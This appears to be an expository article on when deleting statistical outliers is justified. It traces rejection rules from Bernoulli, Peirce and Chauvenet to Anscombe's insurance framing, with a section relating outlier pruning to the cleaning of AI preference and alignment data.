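# When Deleting Outliers Is Justified: Robust Statistics and the Pruning of Alignment Data

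## What an outlier is and why a value can lie far from the rest

An outlier is an observation that lies far from the bulk of the data. Outliers turn up in laboratory notebooks, income surveys and factory records, and more recently in the human judgements that companies collect to train AI models. Astronomers and statisticians have argued since the eighteenth century over whether to drop them. A single outlier can pull an average well away from the other readings, which is a reason to drop it. But the outlier may be correct, in which case dropping it makes the average misleading.

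Take ten readings, arranged by size:

9.7, 9.8, 9.9, 9.9, 10.0, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.4, 14.0

Nine of the ten readings lie within an interval 0.7 wide, and the tenth, 14.0, is 3.6 above its nearest neighbour. The mean (the sum of the readings divided by their number) is 10.40, which only the 14.0 exceeds. Without the 14.0, the mean is 10.00. The median is the middle value of the ordered list, or the midpoint of the middle two values if the list has an even number of entries. It is 10.0 with or without the 14.0.

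Measures of spread behave in the same way. To find the standard deviation, the analyst squares each reading's distance from the mean, adds up the squares, divides by one less than the number of readings and takes the square root. Squaring gives distant values a lot of weight. Here the squares add up to 14.76, 12.96 of which comes from the last reading, and the standard deviation is 1.28. The median absolute deviation, or MAD, is the median of the readings' distances from their own median. Here those distances, in order, are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 4.0, so the MAD is 0.15. Analysts usually multiply the MAD by 1.4826, which, as *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017) explains, makes it agree with the standard deviation when the data follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. The scaled MAD of the ten readings is 0.22.

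| Measure | All ten readings | Without 14.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.40 | 10.00 |
| Median | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Standard deviation | 1.28 | 0.21 |
| Scaled MAD | 0.22 | 0.15 |

The last reading, 14.0, lies 2.8 standard deviations above the mean but 18 scaled MADs above the median. The first figure is so small because the 14.0 itself inflates the standard deviation, an effect statisticians call masking. We can't tell from either figure what caused the reading.

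### Where variation comes from

Anscombe (1960), in *Rejection of Outliers*, used the heights of people employed at one workplace to separate three sources of variation. Inherent variability is the variation in people's actual heights, which would remain even if every measurement were perfect and which nobody can reduce without changing the population. Measurement error arises in the use of the instruments. A reading to the nearest centimetre should be wrong by at most half a centimetre, but occasionally the error is larger. Anscombe also counted arithmetical slips made while working up the original notes as measurement error. Execution error is any other gap between what the investigator meant to do and actually did, such as measuring someone outside the population, measuring something other than height, or choosing a biased sample.

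Only inherent variability is a property of the thing under study. In a study of staff heights, an employee who is 210 centimetres tall belongs in the data, but a visitor of the same height does not, even if the measurement is accurate. A biased sample is harder to notice than either of these because it may contain no unusual values.

Each source could have produced the 14.0. A clerk may have swapped the last two digits of 10.4. Someone may have picked up the wrong object and measured it accurately. Or the quantity may vary, and on one occasion it really was 14.0.

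### Far from the rest, and wrong

Anscombe distinguished outliers from spurious observations, terms that many writers use interchangeably. An outlier is an observation with an abnormally large residual, which is its distance from the fitted value (in the simplest case, the mean). A spurious observation is one affected by an abnormally large error of measurement or execution. An outlier can be identified from the data, but whether an observation is spurious depends on its history, which Anscombe conceded is usually a matter of conjecture. The entry *Outlier* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, by contrast, gives "contaminants" and "spurious or rogue observations" as other names for outliers. Treating these terms as synonyms assumes that a value far from the rest is faulty, which is the step that most needs an argument.

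A value far from the rest can be correct, and an erroneous value can lie close to the others. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, give a made-up sample of twenty values, nineteen of them between 7.36 and 7.92 and one at 17.64. They then suppose that an investigation finds four measurement errors, all caused by a wrong instrument setting. The 17.64 is one of the four, and the other three are among the nineteen values that lie close together. An analyst who deletes only the 17.64 leaves three bad values in the data and misses the problem with the instrument.

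Statisticians speak of contamination when a share of the data comes from a process other than the one under study. In the standard mixture model, each observation has a probability *p* of coming from the contaminating process and 1 − *p* of coming from the intended one. In an example from Iglewicz and Hoaglin, good observations follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while contaminated ones follow a bell curve with the same mean and a standard deviation of 5. If an analyst flags every value above 3 or below −3, the cut-off catches only about 55% of the contaminated observations, because the rest lie in the same range as nearly all the good ones. It also catches 0.27% of the good observations.

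What these percentages imply depends on how common contamination is. If 100 observations in 1,000 are bad, about 55 of them fall beyond the cut-off along with two or three good ones. Almost every value beyond the cut-off is then bad, though about 45 bad values go unnoticed. If 100 observations in 100,000 are bad, about 55 of them again fall beyond the cut-off, but so do about 270 good ones, so a value beyond it is more likely to be good than bad. An analyst therefore cannot tell from distance alone whether an observation is spurious, and also needs some idea of how often gross errors happen in that kind of work.

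The 14.0 is more extreme. If the readings followed a bell curve with the centre and spread of the other nine, a value that far out would practically never occur. So either something went wrong with the reading, or the bell curve is the wrong description of the quantity.

### True values in a long tail

Many quantities do not follow a normal distribution. In a long-tailed population, very large values are rare but far more common than that distribution predicts. Incomes are the usual example. Atkinson and Riani (2015), in *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, list the natural logarithms of ten people's annual incomes. Nine lie between 9.52 and 10.47, and the tenth is 15.21. Even though logarithms compress large values, including the tenth raises the mean from 9.97 to 10.49 and the standard deviation from 0.27 to 1.68.

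When the logarithms are converted back to incomes, nine people earn an average of about 22,000 and the tenth earns about 4 million, or 95% of the group's total. The 4 million figure may be correct. A tax office that deleted it as an outlier would describe the other nine taxpayers fairly but underestimate its revenue by a factor of about twenty. Iglewicz and Hoaglin note more generally that an outlier may indicate only that the analyst has assumed the wrong distribution. In that case, the remedy is a better model.

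Anscombe argued that if the analyst could be sure an outlier came from a gross, uncorrectable error, and had no interest in such errors for their own sake, it would be right to discard the observation and forget it, since "the act of observation would have failed." If the outlier came from a peculiarity of the population, it might still make sense to leave it out of a calculation that assumes a bell curve, but the analyst should report it alongside the result.

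### How much depends on one value

Influence is also a separate matter. The teaching text *Influence and Outliers* defines it as the amount by which a summary changes when the analyst removes the value. In its example, removing the largest of ten salaries lowers the mean from $86,506 to about $53,473. The 14.0 has an influence of 0.40 on the mean of the ten readings and none on their median. Removing the 9.7 shifts the mean by 0.08, and removing the 10.4 leaves it unchanged because that reading equals the mean.

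A value can be far from the rest and still have little influence. The lecture slides *Unusual and Influential Data* illustrate this with a straight line fitted to a cloud of points. A point far above the line hardly tilts it if the point is in the middle of the horizontal range, but a point equally far off at the end of the range can tilt it a lot.

Influence is calculated from the numbers alone, so it can't show whether a value is true. The tenth income is highly influential and may be correct. But high influence does mean that the decision about a value matters, so that value is worth checking before any other. If the check is inconclusive, Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggest running the analysis with and without the doubtful value. For the ten readings, that means reporting both 10.40 and 10.00.

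### What the analysis is meant to estimate

Whether the 14.0 should stay also depends on the target quantity, which is what the analysis is meant to estimate. Suppose first that the ten readings are repeated measurements, in centimetres, of one metal rod. The rod has a single length, so all the variation comes from measurement and execution. If the notebook shows that the clerk swapped two digits, the right response is to restore the 10.4, which gives a mean of 10.04. If nobody can trace the mistake, there is still a strong case for setting the reading aside or using the median, because 14.0 is not plausibly informative about the rod's length.

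Now suppose the same ten numbers are a factory's daily output in tonnes. The factory made 104 tonnes in ten days, a mean of 10.40 a day. An analyst who drops the best day gets a mean of 10.00, which implies a ten-day total of 100 tonnes, four fewer than the factory made. The median is no more accurate. Anscombe addressed this case in a footnote, saying that where most of the variability in an industrial or agricultural process is inherent, the mean yield is "inescapably what ought to be measured" and the median is no substitute.

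Even with the 14.0 kept, 10.40 is not a precise forecast. If ordinary days average 10 tonnes and one day in fifty reaches 14, the long-run mean is 10.08. If one day in five does, the mean is 10.80. Ten days of records are hardly enough to distinguish these cases, so the analyst should keep the value and report a wide margin of uncertainty. If the 14.0 turns out to include a delivery from another plant, it is an execution error, and the analyst should subtract the delivery. For a manager who only wants to know what an ordinary day looks like, the median of all ten readings, 10.0, works well.

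### Human judgements as data

The old question has returned in the training of AI models. Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, then use much smaller sets of examples, called alignment data, to shape how it answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the main kinds. Demonstrations are prompts with good answers for the model to imitate. People wrote the early ones, and other AI models now write many of them. A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, with a label showing which one a rater preferred. The rater may be a paid worker, a user of the product or another AI model. Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, which scores responses as the raters would, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

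Developers rarely use all the data they collect. Removing examples before training is called pruning, and it can be extensive. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, assembled 40 million preference pairs and trained their main reward models on 26 million of them. Some developers describe pruning in statistical terms. The procedure behind the public data set *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) keeps the three ratings for each task that agree most with one another, in order to "filter out outlier annotations."

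*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) defines the cleaning of preference data by assuming that the data mix high-quality and low-quality examples. This is the contamination model applied to preference pairs instead of readings. The cleaner's task is to remove or correct the low-quality examples, for example a pair whose label favours one response although the other is "genuinely preferable". A better instrument can show which measurement of a rod was wrong, but checking a preference depends on whose judgement the model is meant to follow. A rater who disagrees with the others may have made a mistake or may want something different. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) accordingly describes the reward model as an approximation to an unknown function.

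A value can also be treated as an outlier only because it lies far from the rest, without any evidence that it is an error. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P²-DPO*, had a model that answers questions about images generate 5,733 of its own preference pairs. For each pair, they computed how much more probable the preferred response was than the other one under the original model. They kept only the central 95% of these margins, on the grounds that extreme pairs teach the model less, and cited standard statistical practice for excluding outliers. They also removed pairs with very unnatural wording, which left 5,446 pairs. The 287 pairs removed are almost exactly 5% of the total, the share that a central-95% rule removes from any data set, whether or not it contains bad examples.

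## Rejecting a value for its size alone: the first rules and the objections to them

Astronomers deleted discordant observations long before anyone proposed a rule for doing so. Beckman and Cook (1983), in *Outlier … … …. s*, infer from Daniel Bernoulli's 1777 remarks that the practice was already common by then. Such deletions could change a result considerably. Harter (1974), in *The Method of Least Squares and Some Alternatives*, recounts how Roger Boscovich tried in 1755 to work out how much the earth is flattened at the poles. Boscovich had five measurements of the length of a degree of latitude, and each of the ten possible pairs gave a different answer. Averaging all ten gave a flattening of 1/255, while leaving out the two most discrepant pairs gave 1/195, about 30% more. Boscovich reported both figures and was satisfied with neither.

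Others deleted observations with more confidence. In 1763, James Short estimated the sun's parallax from a transit of Venus by averaging only the observations within a set distance of the general mean. In 1805, Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method of least squares, which fits a formula by making the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. He advised readers to drop any observation whose error they themselves judged too large, then fit the rest again.

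### The case for a fixed rule

The argument for replacing that judgement with a rule has three premises: gross errors occur, a large deviation is evidence of one, and a fixed rule removes arbitrariness.

Almost everyone agrees that gross errors occur. Anscombe noticed that even writers who condemn all rejection of observations tend to make an exception for "obviously incorrect readings".

Whether a value's size is evidence of a gross error depends on how rarely ordinary errors are that large. If ordinary errors follow a normal distribution, an error of more than three standard deviations occurs about once in 370 readings, and one of more than five about once in 1.7 million. If gross errors of that size affect even one reading in 100,000, a value five standard deviations out is much more likely to be a gross error than an ordinary one. But this inference depends on both the distribution of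 ordinary errors and the frequency of large gross errors.

The risk of arbitrary rejection is a reason to have a fixed rule, but not specifically one that deletes values. An analyst who can see which reading spoils a neat result has a motive to find fault with it. A fixed rule for deleting values removes that choice, but so does a rule never to reject any, and a rule that deletes still requires someone to choose the cut-off.

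### Bernoulli, Euler and Bessel

Daniel Bernoulli objected that astronomers threw out the observations they thought too far from the truth and then gave all the others equal weight. He would reject an observation only if an accident had made it questionable, not because of its size.

He also looked for something better than the plain mean. His nephew Jean Bernoulli, in *Mean to take among observations*, summarised a manuscript that Daniel had sent him in 1769. Daniel drew a semicircle over the observations, with a radius equal to the largest error the observer could make or a little more, and weighted each observation by the height of the semicircle above it. He then moved the semicircle's centre to the weighted average and repeated the calculation until the average stopped changing. In his example, the observations are 0, 900 and 1,200, and the radius is 1,000. The plain mean is 700, but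 the weighted average is about 790 because the stray 0 counts for less than the other two.

Daniel Bernoulli's published version has the opposite effect. He now treated the semicircle as the law of error and chose the value that made the three observations jointly most probable, an early use of maximum likelihood. For the same three numbers this gives about 641, which is closer to the stray 0 than the plain mean is. If no error can exceed 1,000, the true value must lie within 1,000 of every observation, so the most distant observation restricts its range the most.

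Bernoulli had looked for the value that maximized the product of the errors' probabilities. Leonhard Euler, commenting on the paper, proposed maximizing the sum of the fourth powers of those probabilities instead. An observation with zero probability rules out a candidate value under Bernoulli's criterion but adds nothing to Euler's sum. Applied to 0, 900 and 1,200, Euler's criterion discards the 0 and gives 1,050, the average of the other two. Harter calls Euler's arguments unconvincing and agrees with the historian Isaac Todhunter that the weak part of Bernoulli's method was the semicircle. The range from 641 to 1,050 shows how much the treatment of one distant value depends on assumptions that three observations cannot test.

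The German astronomer Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel wrote in an 1838 work on surveying that he had never rejected an observation merely because of its large residual, and that he let every completed observation count equally. He argued that "only through strict observance of this rule could we remove arbitrariness" from the results.

Bessel's rule is as fixed as any cut-off and leaves the analyst nothing to decide once the readings are recorded. An observer can still abandon an observation halfway, for example because a cloud passes, but does so without knowing how it would have affected the result. However, the rule also keeps unnoticed blunders in the data. If the ten readings from the previous section are measurements of a metal rod, and a clerk wrote 14.0 for 10.4 and left no trace of the error, Bessel's rule gives a mean of 10.40 when the correct figure is 10.04.

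### Peirce's criterion

In 1852 the American mathematician Benjamin Peirce published the first rejection rule that rested on a probability argument. Suppose an analyst has *n* observations and doubts *k* of them. Peirce compared two accounts of the data. In one, all *n* errors are ordinary and follow a single bell curve, which has to be wide enough to take in the doubtful values. In the other, the *k* doubtful values are abnormal and the rest follow a narrower curve. The narrower curve fits the remaining errors better, so a fair comparison has to make an allowance for how unlikely it is that *k* abnormal values occurred. The criterion rejects the doubtful values if

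*P*₀ < *P*₁ × *y*ᵏ(1 − *y*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

*P*₀ is the probability of the errors when the doubtful observations are kept, *P*₁ is the probability of the errors that remain after rejection, and *y* is the probability that any one observation is abnormal. The factor after the multiplication sign is the probability that the *k* doubtful observations are abnormal and the others are not. Peirce set *y* equal to *k*/*n*, the fraction of observations that are doubtful.

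For the ten readings with the 14.0 in doubt, *y* is 0.1 and the last factor is 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or 0.039. *P*₀ includes the 14.0 as the probability that an ordinary error is at least that large. This makes *P*₁ about 49,000 times *P*₀. Multiplying by 0.039 reduces the ratio to about 1,900, still far above 1, so the criterion rejects the 14.0.

The astronomer Benjamin Apthorp Gould spared observers this calculation by turning the criterion into tables, which the United States Coast Survey printed with directions for their use. Ross (2003), in *Peirce's criterion for the elimination of suspect experimental data*, reproduces them in modern form. With ten observations and one in doubt, the limit is 1.878 standard deviations from the mean. The 14.0 lies 2.81 away, so the analyst rejects it. The analyst then supposes that two observations are doubtful, keeping the original mean and standard deviation,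 and the limit falls to 1.570. The next most distant reading, 9.7, is only 0.55 standard deviations from the mean, so the analyst keeps it and stops.

### Chauvenet's rule

William Chauvenet reproduced Peirce's argument in an 1863 astronomy manual and added a simpler rule of his own. Assuming that all the errors follow the bell curve, the analyst calculates how many of the *n* observations should deviate at least as far as the doubtful one, and rejects that observation if the expected number is less than one half. This is equivalent to rejecting a value if the probability of so large a deviation is below 1/(2*n*).

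The 14.0 lies 2.81 standard deviations from the mean, and under the bell curve an error at least that large in either direction has a probability of about 0.005. The expected number of such errors in ten readings is therefore about 0.05, well under one half, so the rule rejects the 14.0. For ten readings the limit is 1.96 standard deviations, so here the rule would reject anything below 7.89 or above 12.91.

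Chauvenet preferred Peirce's criterion and offered his own to give readers "greater confidence in the correctness and value of Peirce's Criterion". But Chauvenet's simpler rule was the one that lasted, and Mansfield Merriman's *A Text-Book on the Method of Least Squares* included a table for applying it. In 2003 Ross listed government laboratories, aircraft manufacturers and universities that used Chauvenet's rule, while Peirce's was virtually unknown.

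The rule also discards good observations. Suppose that all *n* readings are good, that their errors follow the bell curve exactly, and that the analyst knows its centre and spread. Each reading then has a probability of 1/(2*n*) of falling beyond the limit. The probability that none does is (1 − 1/(2*n*))ⁿ, which approaches e^(−1/2), or 0.607, as *n* grows. So the rule discards at least one reading from about 39% of large samples in which every reading is good. For ten readings the figure is 40%.

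If the analyst must estimate the centre and spread from the same ten readings, the figure drops to a little over a quarter, because an extreme reading widens the limits. It climbs back towards 39% in larger samples. The rule never becomes safe for good data, however large the sample, because its limits widen only enough to keep the expected loss at half an observation per sample.

### How often do mistakes happen?

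George Biddle Airy, Britain's Astronomer Royal, soon attacked Peirce's criterion. The bibliography *Miscellaneous Investigations 1851-1865* lists an 1856 letter from Airy opposing the criterion and a detailed reply to his objections from the American astronomer Joseph Winlock. The economist and statistician Francis Edgeworth surveyed the dispute in *On Discordant Observations* (1887). He understood Airy to hold that probability theory supplies no criterion for rejecting observations, and that people can only use common sense to throw out certain huge errors. Edgeworth called this the "No-method".

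Airy's position is hard to refute from the size of the deviation alone, because the analyst also needs to know how often mistakes happen. In 1868 the English astronomer Edward James Stone proposed rejecting an observation if an ordinary error that large was less probable than a mistake. The analyst had to estimate the probability of a mistake beforehand. For the 14.0, the probability of an ordinary error that large is 0.005. An analyst who expects one reading in a hundred to be a mistake should therefore reject the 14.0, while one who expects one in a thousand should keep it.

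Stone's rule makes the disagreement explicit, but its comparison is still rough. It compares the chance that a good reading would fall as far out as the suspect one with the chance of a blunder of any size, even though many blunders are small.

Edgeworth found a subtler flaw. An analyst tests the most extreme reading in the set, not one picked at random. He illustrated this with the digits of π. In the first 608 digits, 7 appears about 44 times instead of the expected 61, and the mathematician Augustus De Morgan had implied that this was no accident. The odds against so large a deviation are about 45 to 1 for a digit chosen in advance, but only about 5 to 1 for the most deviant of the ten digits, which is the one De Morgan chose. Similarly, the probability that one particular reading out of ten lies at least 2.81 standard deviations from the mean is 0.005, while the probability that at least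 one of the ten does is nearly 0.05. Chauvenet's rule allows for this by multiplying the probability for a single reading by *n*, the number of readings.

Edgeworth pointed out that Chauvenet's rule amounts to assuming that a set of readings is as likely as not to contain a mistake, whatever the size of the set. This implies a rate of one mistake per twenty readings in a set of ten and one per two thousand in a set of a thousand, but observers don't become a hundred times more careful by taking more readings.

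Peirce's criterion has the same problem. Setting *y* to *k*/*n* is an arbitrary assumption about rejection, though Ross recommends the criterion over Chauvenet's on the ground that it makes none. The analyst uses the number of doubted values to set the supposed frequency of abnormal values, then uses that frequency to help decide whether the doubt is justified. Edgeworth wrote that he could not follow the reasoning by which Peirce arrived at a definite value for *y*.

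The two rules can also give different results for the same data. Ross takes ten pressure readings with a mean of 98.6 kilopascals and a standard deviation of 5.02. The two lowest, 89.0 and 90.0, look suspect. Chauvenet's rule keeps both because its limit is 9.84 from the mean. Peirce's limit is 9.43 for one doubtful value, which removes the 89.0, and 7.88 for two, which removes the 90.0 as well. The mean is then 100.9. A laboratory that adopts either rule in advance removes the analyst's discretion over a particular set of readings, but whether the mean is 98.6 or 100.9 still depends on which rule someone chose.

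### A yardstick made from the same data

Peirce and Chauvenet both measured deviations in standard deviations, and in practice the analyst computes the standard deviation from the same observations being tested. Edgeworth raised two opposing objections to this.

One objection is that a small sample gives too rough an idea of the centre and spread of the errors to justify an exact limit. In Chauvenet's worked example, with 15 observations, the limit was 1.22 and the rule rejected a residual of 1.40. Edgeworth calculated that uncertainty about the mean alone should raise the limit to 1.30. He said uncertainty about the spread should raise it by as much again, which would be enough to keep the observation. The case was close, since his rounded figures add up to only 1.38. He found a clearer one in Merriman's textbook, where the rule had rejected a value of 4.61 against a limit of 4.30. The corrected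 limit was well above that value.

The other objection is that the test is circular, because it uses the doubtful value to estimate how much good observations vary, even though that value may be a mistake. In a footnote, Edgeworth suggested that it might be more correct to calculate the mean and spread from the other observations alone, which would tighten the limit and might cancel his first correction. The reading of 14.0 lies 2.81 standard deviations from the mean of all ten readings, but 19 from the mean of the other nine when measured by their own spread.

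However, calculating the mean and standard deviation without the suspect reading does not solve the problem on its own. Suppose the 14.0 had never occurred and the analyst had only the other nine readings, an unremarkable set running from 9.7 to 10.4. The natural suspect is the highest, 10.4. The remaining eight have a mean of 9.95 and a standard deviation of 0.16, so the 10.4 lies 2.81 standard deviations out, the same distance as the 14.0 when all ten readings were included. An analyst who applied Chauvenet's limit to that figure would delete the 10.4. Leaving out the most extreme reading makes any sample look less spread out than it is, so the limit has to be wider. A later section covers the opposite danger, that two bad values inflate the spread enough that neither is rejected.

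### Errors that do not follow the bell curve

All these probabilities come from the bell curve, or Gaussian law, so the rules reject too many correct values when the errors have longer tails.

Chauvenet's rule can discard many more good observations when the errors don't follow the bell curve. In 1774 Pierre Simon Laplace worked with a different law, in which the probability of an error falls off exponentially with its size. This law has a sharper peak and longer tails than the bell curve. In a sample of 100, Chauvenet's limit is about 2.81 standard deviations from the mean. If the errors follow the bell curve, an average of half an observation per sample falls beyond that limit. If they follow Laplace's law with the same standard deviation, the average is nearly two, and the rule discards at least one observation from about 85% of samples that contain no mistakes.

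Edgeworth thought that much of the quarrel over rejection came from unstated differences about where discordant values originate. He constructed examples from sums of ten random digits, which average 45. In one set, the only possible mistake was to add or subtract 100:

45, 23, 31, 50, 42, 45, 136

Anyone who knows this can be certain that the 136 is a mistake, since ten digits cannot add up to that much. The 23 is certainly good, although the odds against so low a sum were about 100 to 1. Airy's common sense is enough here, and a rule based on probability can only do harm, because it will occasionally delete a good value.

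In another set, the mistake was to record the sum or difference of two such numbers:

50, 54, 41, 73, 46, 38, 49

The odds are about 250 to 1 against an ordinary sum falling as far out as 73. A mistake could also have produced the 73, and nobody can tell from the numbers which happened. Edgeworth thought Stone's rule suited this situation well, because large mistakes are too rare to cancel one another out.

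His last set contained no mistakes at all. Each value was an average of random digits, scaled so that the true answer was again 45, but some averages used many digits and others very few:

31, 45, 43, 100, 43, 47.5, 100

Each of the two values of 100 comes from a single digit. They are genuine but very imprecise measurements, and they raise the mean to 58.5. The appropriate remedy is to give them less weight rather than delete them.

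### Rejecting again

Harold Jeffreys (1932), in *An Alternative to the Rejection of Observations*, gave a reason for distrusting any rule that rejects values for their size alone: deleting one value can put another outside the limit. Suppose an analyst rejects everything more than 4 standard deviations from the mean, and one observation lies 4.5 away. Deleting it shifts the mean by about 4.5/*n* standard deviations and shrinks the computed spread, so the new limits may exclude an observation that the old ones included.

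The ten readings show how odd the results can be. The 10.4 at first equalled the mean exactly, so no rule based on distance from the mean could have rejected it. Once the 14.0 is deleted, the mean is 10.00, the standard deviation is 0.21, and the 10.4 is the most distant of the nine remaining readings, at 1.89 standard deviations. Chauvenet's limit for nine readings is 1.91, so his rule narrowly keeps it. Peirce's limit for one doubtful value in nine is 1.824, so an analyst who restarted Peirce's test would delete the 10.4 next, though it was originally the least suspicious of the ten.

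Peirce's procedure is partly protected against the cascade. In the version Ross sets out, the analyst keeps the original mean and standard deviation throughout, and the 10.4 is never flagged. But the limit still tightens with every round. In the pressure example, the 90.0 passed the test while only one value was in doubt and failed once the 89.0 had been removed. An analyst can also end the cascade by stopping after one round, but must then justify stopping there.

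### When a value is suspect but still informative

Edgeworth asked why an analyst should reject a discordant value even when certain that it came from a less precise source than the others. The English mathematician J. W. L. Glaisher, who wrote on the dispute in 1872 and 1873, had suggested keeping such a value but giving it less weight, and Edgeworth agreed that this was best where possible. Where it was not, he thought the choice between keeping the value at full weight and rejecting it was "a very delicate question".

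Edgeworth's answer depended largely on whether the analyst "aimed at being most frequently right or least seriously wrong". Rejecting moderately discordant values may make the estimate slightly worse most of the time and still be worthwhile if it prevents an occasional disaster. He defended Stone's rule on these grounds. It would sometimes throw away good observations, but that could be acceptable if it also removed serious mistakes.

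This is a better argument for rejection than the claim that a rule can identify mistakes. It doesn't require the rejected value to be wrong, but large mistakes must be common enough, and the loss from deleting good values small enough, for the rule to do more good than harm.

### Wright's rule

Thomas Wallace Wright, an American writer on the adjustment of observations, had already proposed a rule with a similar justification in 1884. He intended it for someone who did the calculations but had not made the observations, and so had no other way to judge them. As Anscombe reports it, the rule rejects any observation whose residual exceeds five times the probable error, the distance within which half of all errors fall. Under the bell curve, the probable error is 0.6745 standard deviations, so Wright's limit is 3.37 standard deviations.

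Wright argued that if the errors follow the bell curve, the rule rejects only about one observation in a thousand, "and therefore little damage will be done in any case." The rate is closer to one in 1,340. Unlike Chauvenet's limit, Wright's does not change with the number of observations. The table compares the two for good data when the analyst knows the centre and spread of the errors.

| Number of good observations | Chauvenet's limit, in standard deviations | Chance that Chauvenet's rule discards at least one | Chance that Wright's rule discards at least one |
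|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.96 | 40% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 2.81 | 39% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 3.48 | 39% | 53% |

For a small set of good readings, Wright's rule is much safer than Chauvenet's. In a set of a thousand, Wright's rule is more likely to remove something, but it removes less than one observation on average, and a single value has little influence on the mean of so many.

The rule depends on how well the analyst knows the spread. If the analyst computes the standard deviation from all ten readings, the 14.0 is 2.81 standard deviations from the mean, and the analyst keeps it. If the analyst knows from long experience with the instrument that its standard deviation is 0.25, the limit is 0.84 from the mean, and the analyst rejects the 14.0, which is 3.60 from the mean. The rule would also reject more good observations if the errors had longer tails than the normal distribution. Under Laplace's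 law, about one good observation in 120 would fall beyond 3.37 standard deviations, more than eight times the one in a thousand that Wright allowed for.

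## Rejection as insurance: what a rule costs and what it protects against

Wright defended his limit by pointing out that it would do little damage to good data. Most others who proposed rejection rules also began with how often a rule would delete a good observation, and Anscombe asked why that frequency should matter. He estimated roughly that Peirce's and Chauvenet's rules delete something from about half of all good samples. The statisticians of 1960, whom he described as "bemused by 5%", preferred rules that delete something from about one good sample in twenty. He wrote that nobody had explained that choice and that "no one seems to have asked" about it.

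The 5% came from significance testing. A significance test checks whether the data would be surprising if some hypothesis were true. Here the hypothesis is that every reading is good, and the analyst fixes the rate of false alarms in advance. Anscombe thought such tests suited studies of whether and how often gross errors occur in a field. But a chemist who runs routine analyses may already be convinced that they occur, and wants accurate results despite them. Pearson and Chandra Sekar (1936) had partly anticipated this objection in *A Criterion for the Rejection of Outlying Observations*, warning that controlling false alarms does not by itself give an experimenter an efficient tool.

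### Premium and protection

Anscombe compared a rejection rule to fire insurance. A householder wants to know what the policy costs, how much protection it gives, and how likely a fire is. Someone who accepts that fires happen will not worry much about their exact frequency if the policy is cheap and the protection is good.

He measured cost and protection by their effect on the accuracy of the estimate. The premium is the percentage by which the rule raises the variance of the estimate (the square of its standard deviation) when all the data are good and follow a bell curve. The protection is the reduction in mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth, when some of the data are spurious. Guttman and Smith (1969), in *Investigation of Rules for Dealing With Outliers in Small Samples*, wrote the two as fractions:

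premium = (*V*ᵣ − *V*) / *V*

protection = (*M* − *M*ᵣ) / *M*

*V* and *M* are the variance and mean squared error of the plain mean, and the subscript *r* marks the same quantities when the analyst uses the rule.

A premium of 2% is small. In a large sample, it reduces precision as much as losing one reading in fifty at random. Anscombe pointed out that rounding readings to the nearest half standard deviation also raises the variance by about 2%, and that people commonly regard this as negligible.

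The premium depends on both how many good readings a rule deletes and how far they lie from the mean. In a sample of *n* good readings, with distances measured in standard deviations, the variance of the mean is 1/*n*. Deleting a reading at distance *d* from the mean shifts the mean by about *d*/*n*, which adds about *d*²/*n*² to the variance. A rule that deletes a fraction *α* of good readings makes *nα* deletions on average, adding about *αd*²/*n* in all. The premium is therefore roughly *α* times the average squared distance of the deleted readings. Deleting 0.17% of readings at random would give a premium of 0.17%, but deleting the most distant 0.17% gives a premium nearly twelve times as large.

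Anscombe tabulated the results for a large sample when the analyst knows the spread of ordinary errors:

| Premium | Cut-off, in standard deviations | Good readings rejected | Error against which the rule protects well, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.14 | 0.17% | 5.1 |
| 1% | 3.37 | 0.08% | 5.4 |

He considered a rule to protect well if one spurious reading does no more harm than losing one and a half good ones. The rule then misses the bad reading about 2% of the time. If the error is only as large as the cut-off, the rule misses it about half the time, because ordinary variation is as likely to bring the reading back inside the limit as to push it further out.

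Halving the premium hardly weakens the protection. The rule in the 1% row is also Wright's rule, and Anscombe concluded that his results supported Wright against those who fixed a rejection rate per experiment. Chauvenet's limit widens with sample size, so its premium is nearly 5% for 100 readings but about 0.7% for 1,000, though he gives no reason why a small data set should need a higher premium.

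### What the policy pays in a sample of ten

Guttman and Smith simulated samples of ten readings in which one reading had an error of a fixed size. The rule deleted the reading farthest from the mean only if it lay beyond the cut-off. The analyst again knew the spread.

| Size of the error, in standard deviations | Protection at a 1% premium (cut-off 3.23) | Protection at a 5% premium (cut-off 2.68) |
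|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2% | −6% |
| 2 | −1% | −4% |
| 3 | 10% | 17% |
| 4 | 37% | 46% |
| 6 | 76% | 76% |
| 10 | 90% | 90% |

For errors of one or two standard deviations, the rule makes the estimate slightly worse. A stricter rule helps with errors of three or four standard deviations but gives no further benefit at six.

These figures also show how common gross errors must be for the rule to reduce error overall. With no rule, an error of six standard deviations in one reading out of ten multiplies the mean squared error by 4.6. The rule removes 76% of that, or about 3.5 times the ordinary variance, while its premium is 0.01 times the ordinary variance in each good sample. The rule therefore reduces error overall if more than about one sample in 350 contains such an error. For errors of three standard deviations, the threshold is one sample in twenty. Stone's rule depended on the analyst's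 estimate of how often mistakes happen, but a very rough estimate is enough to decide whether to use a rejection rule if the mistakes are large.

If the analyst knows that the instrument's standard deviation is 0.25, a rule with a 1% premium deletes the 14.0 from the earlier set of ten readings, as Wright's rule does. On good data, the rule raises the standard deviation of the mean from 0.0791 to 0.0795. If the 14.0 is a blunder, deleting it prevents an error of about 0.40 in the mean.

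### Three readings and an unknown spread

An analyst who does not know the spread has to estimate it from the readings, and the rule fails when there are only three. Guttman and Smith explain that, whatever the three values are, the one farthest from the mean lies between 1 and 1.155 sample standard deviations from it, so a cut-off below 1 always deletes a reading and a cut-off above 1.155 never does.

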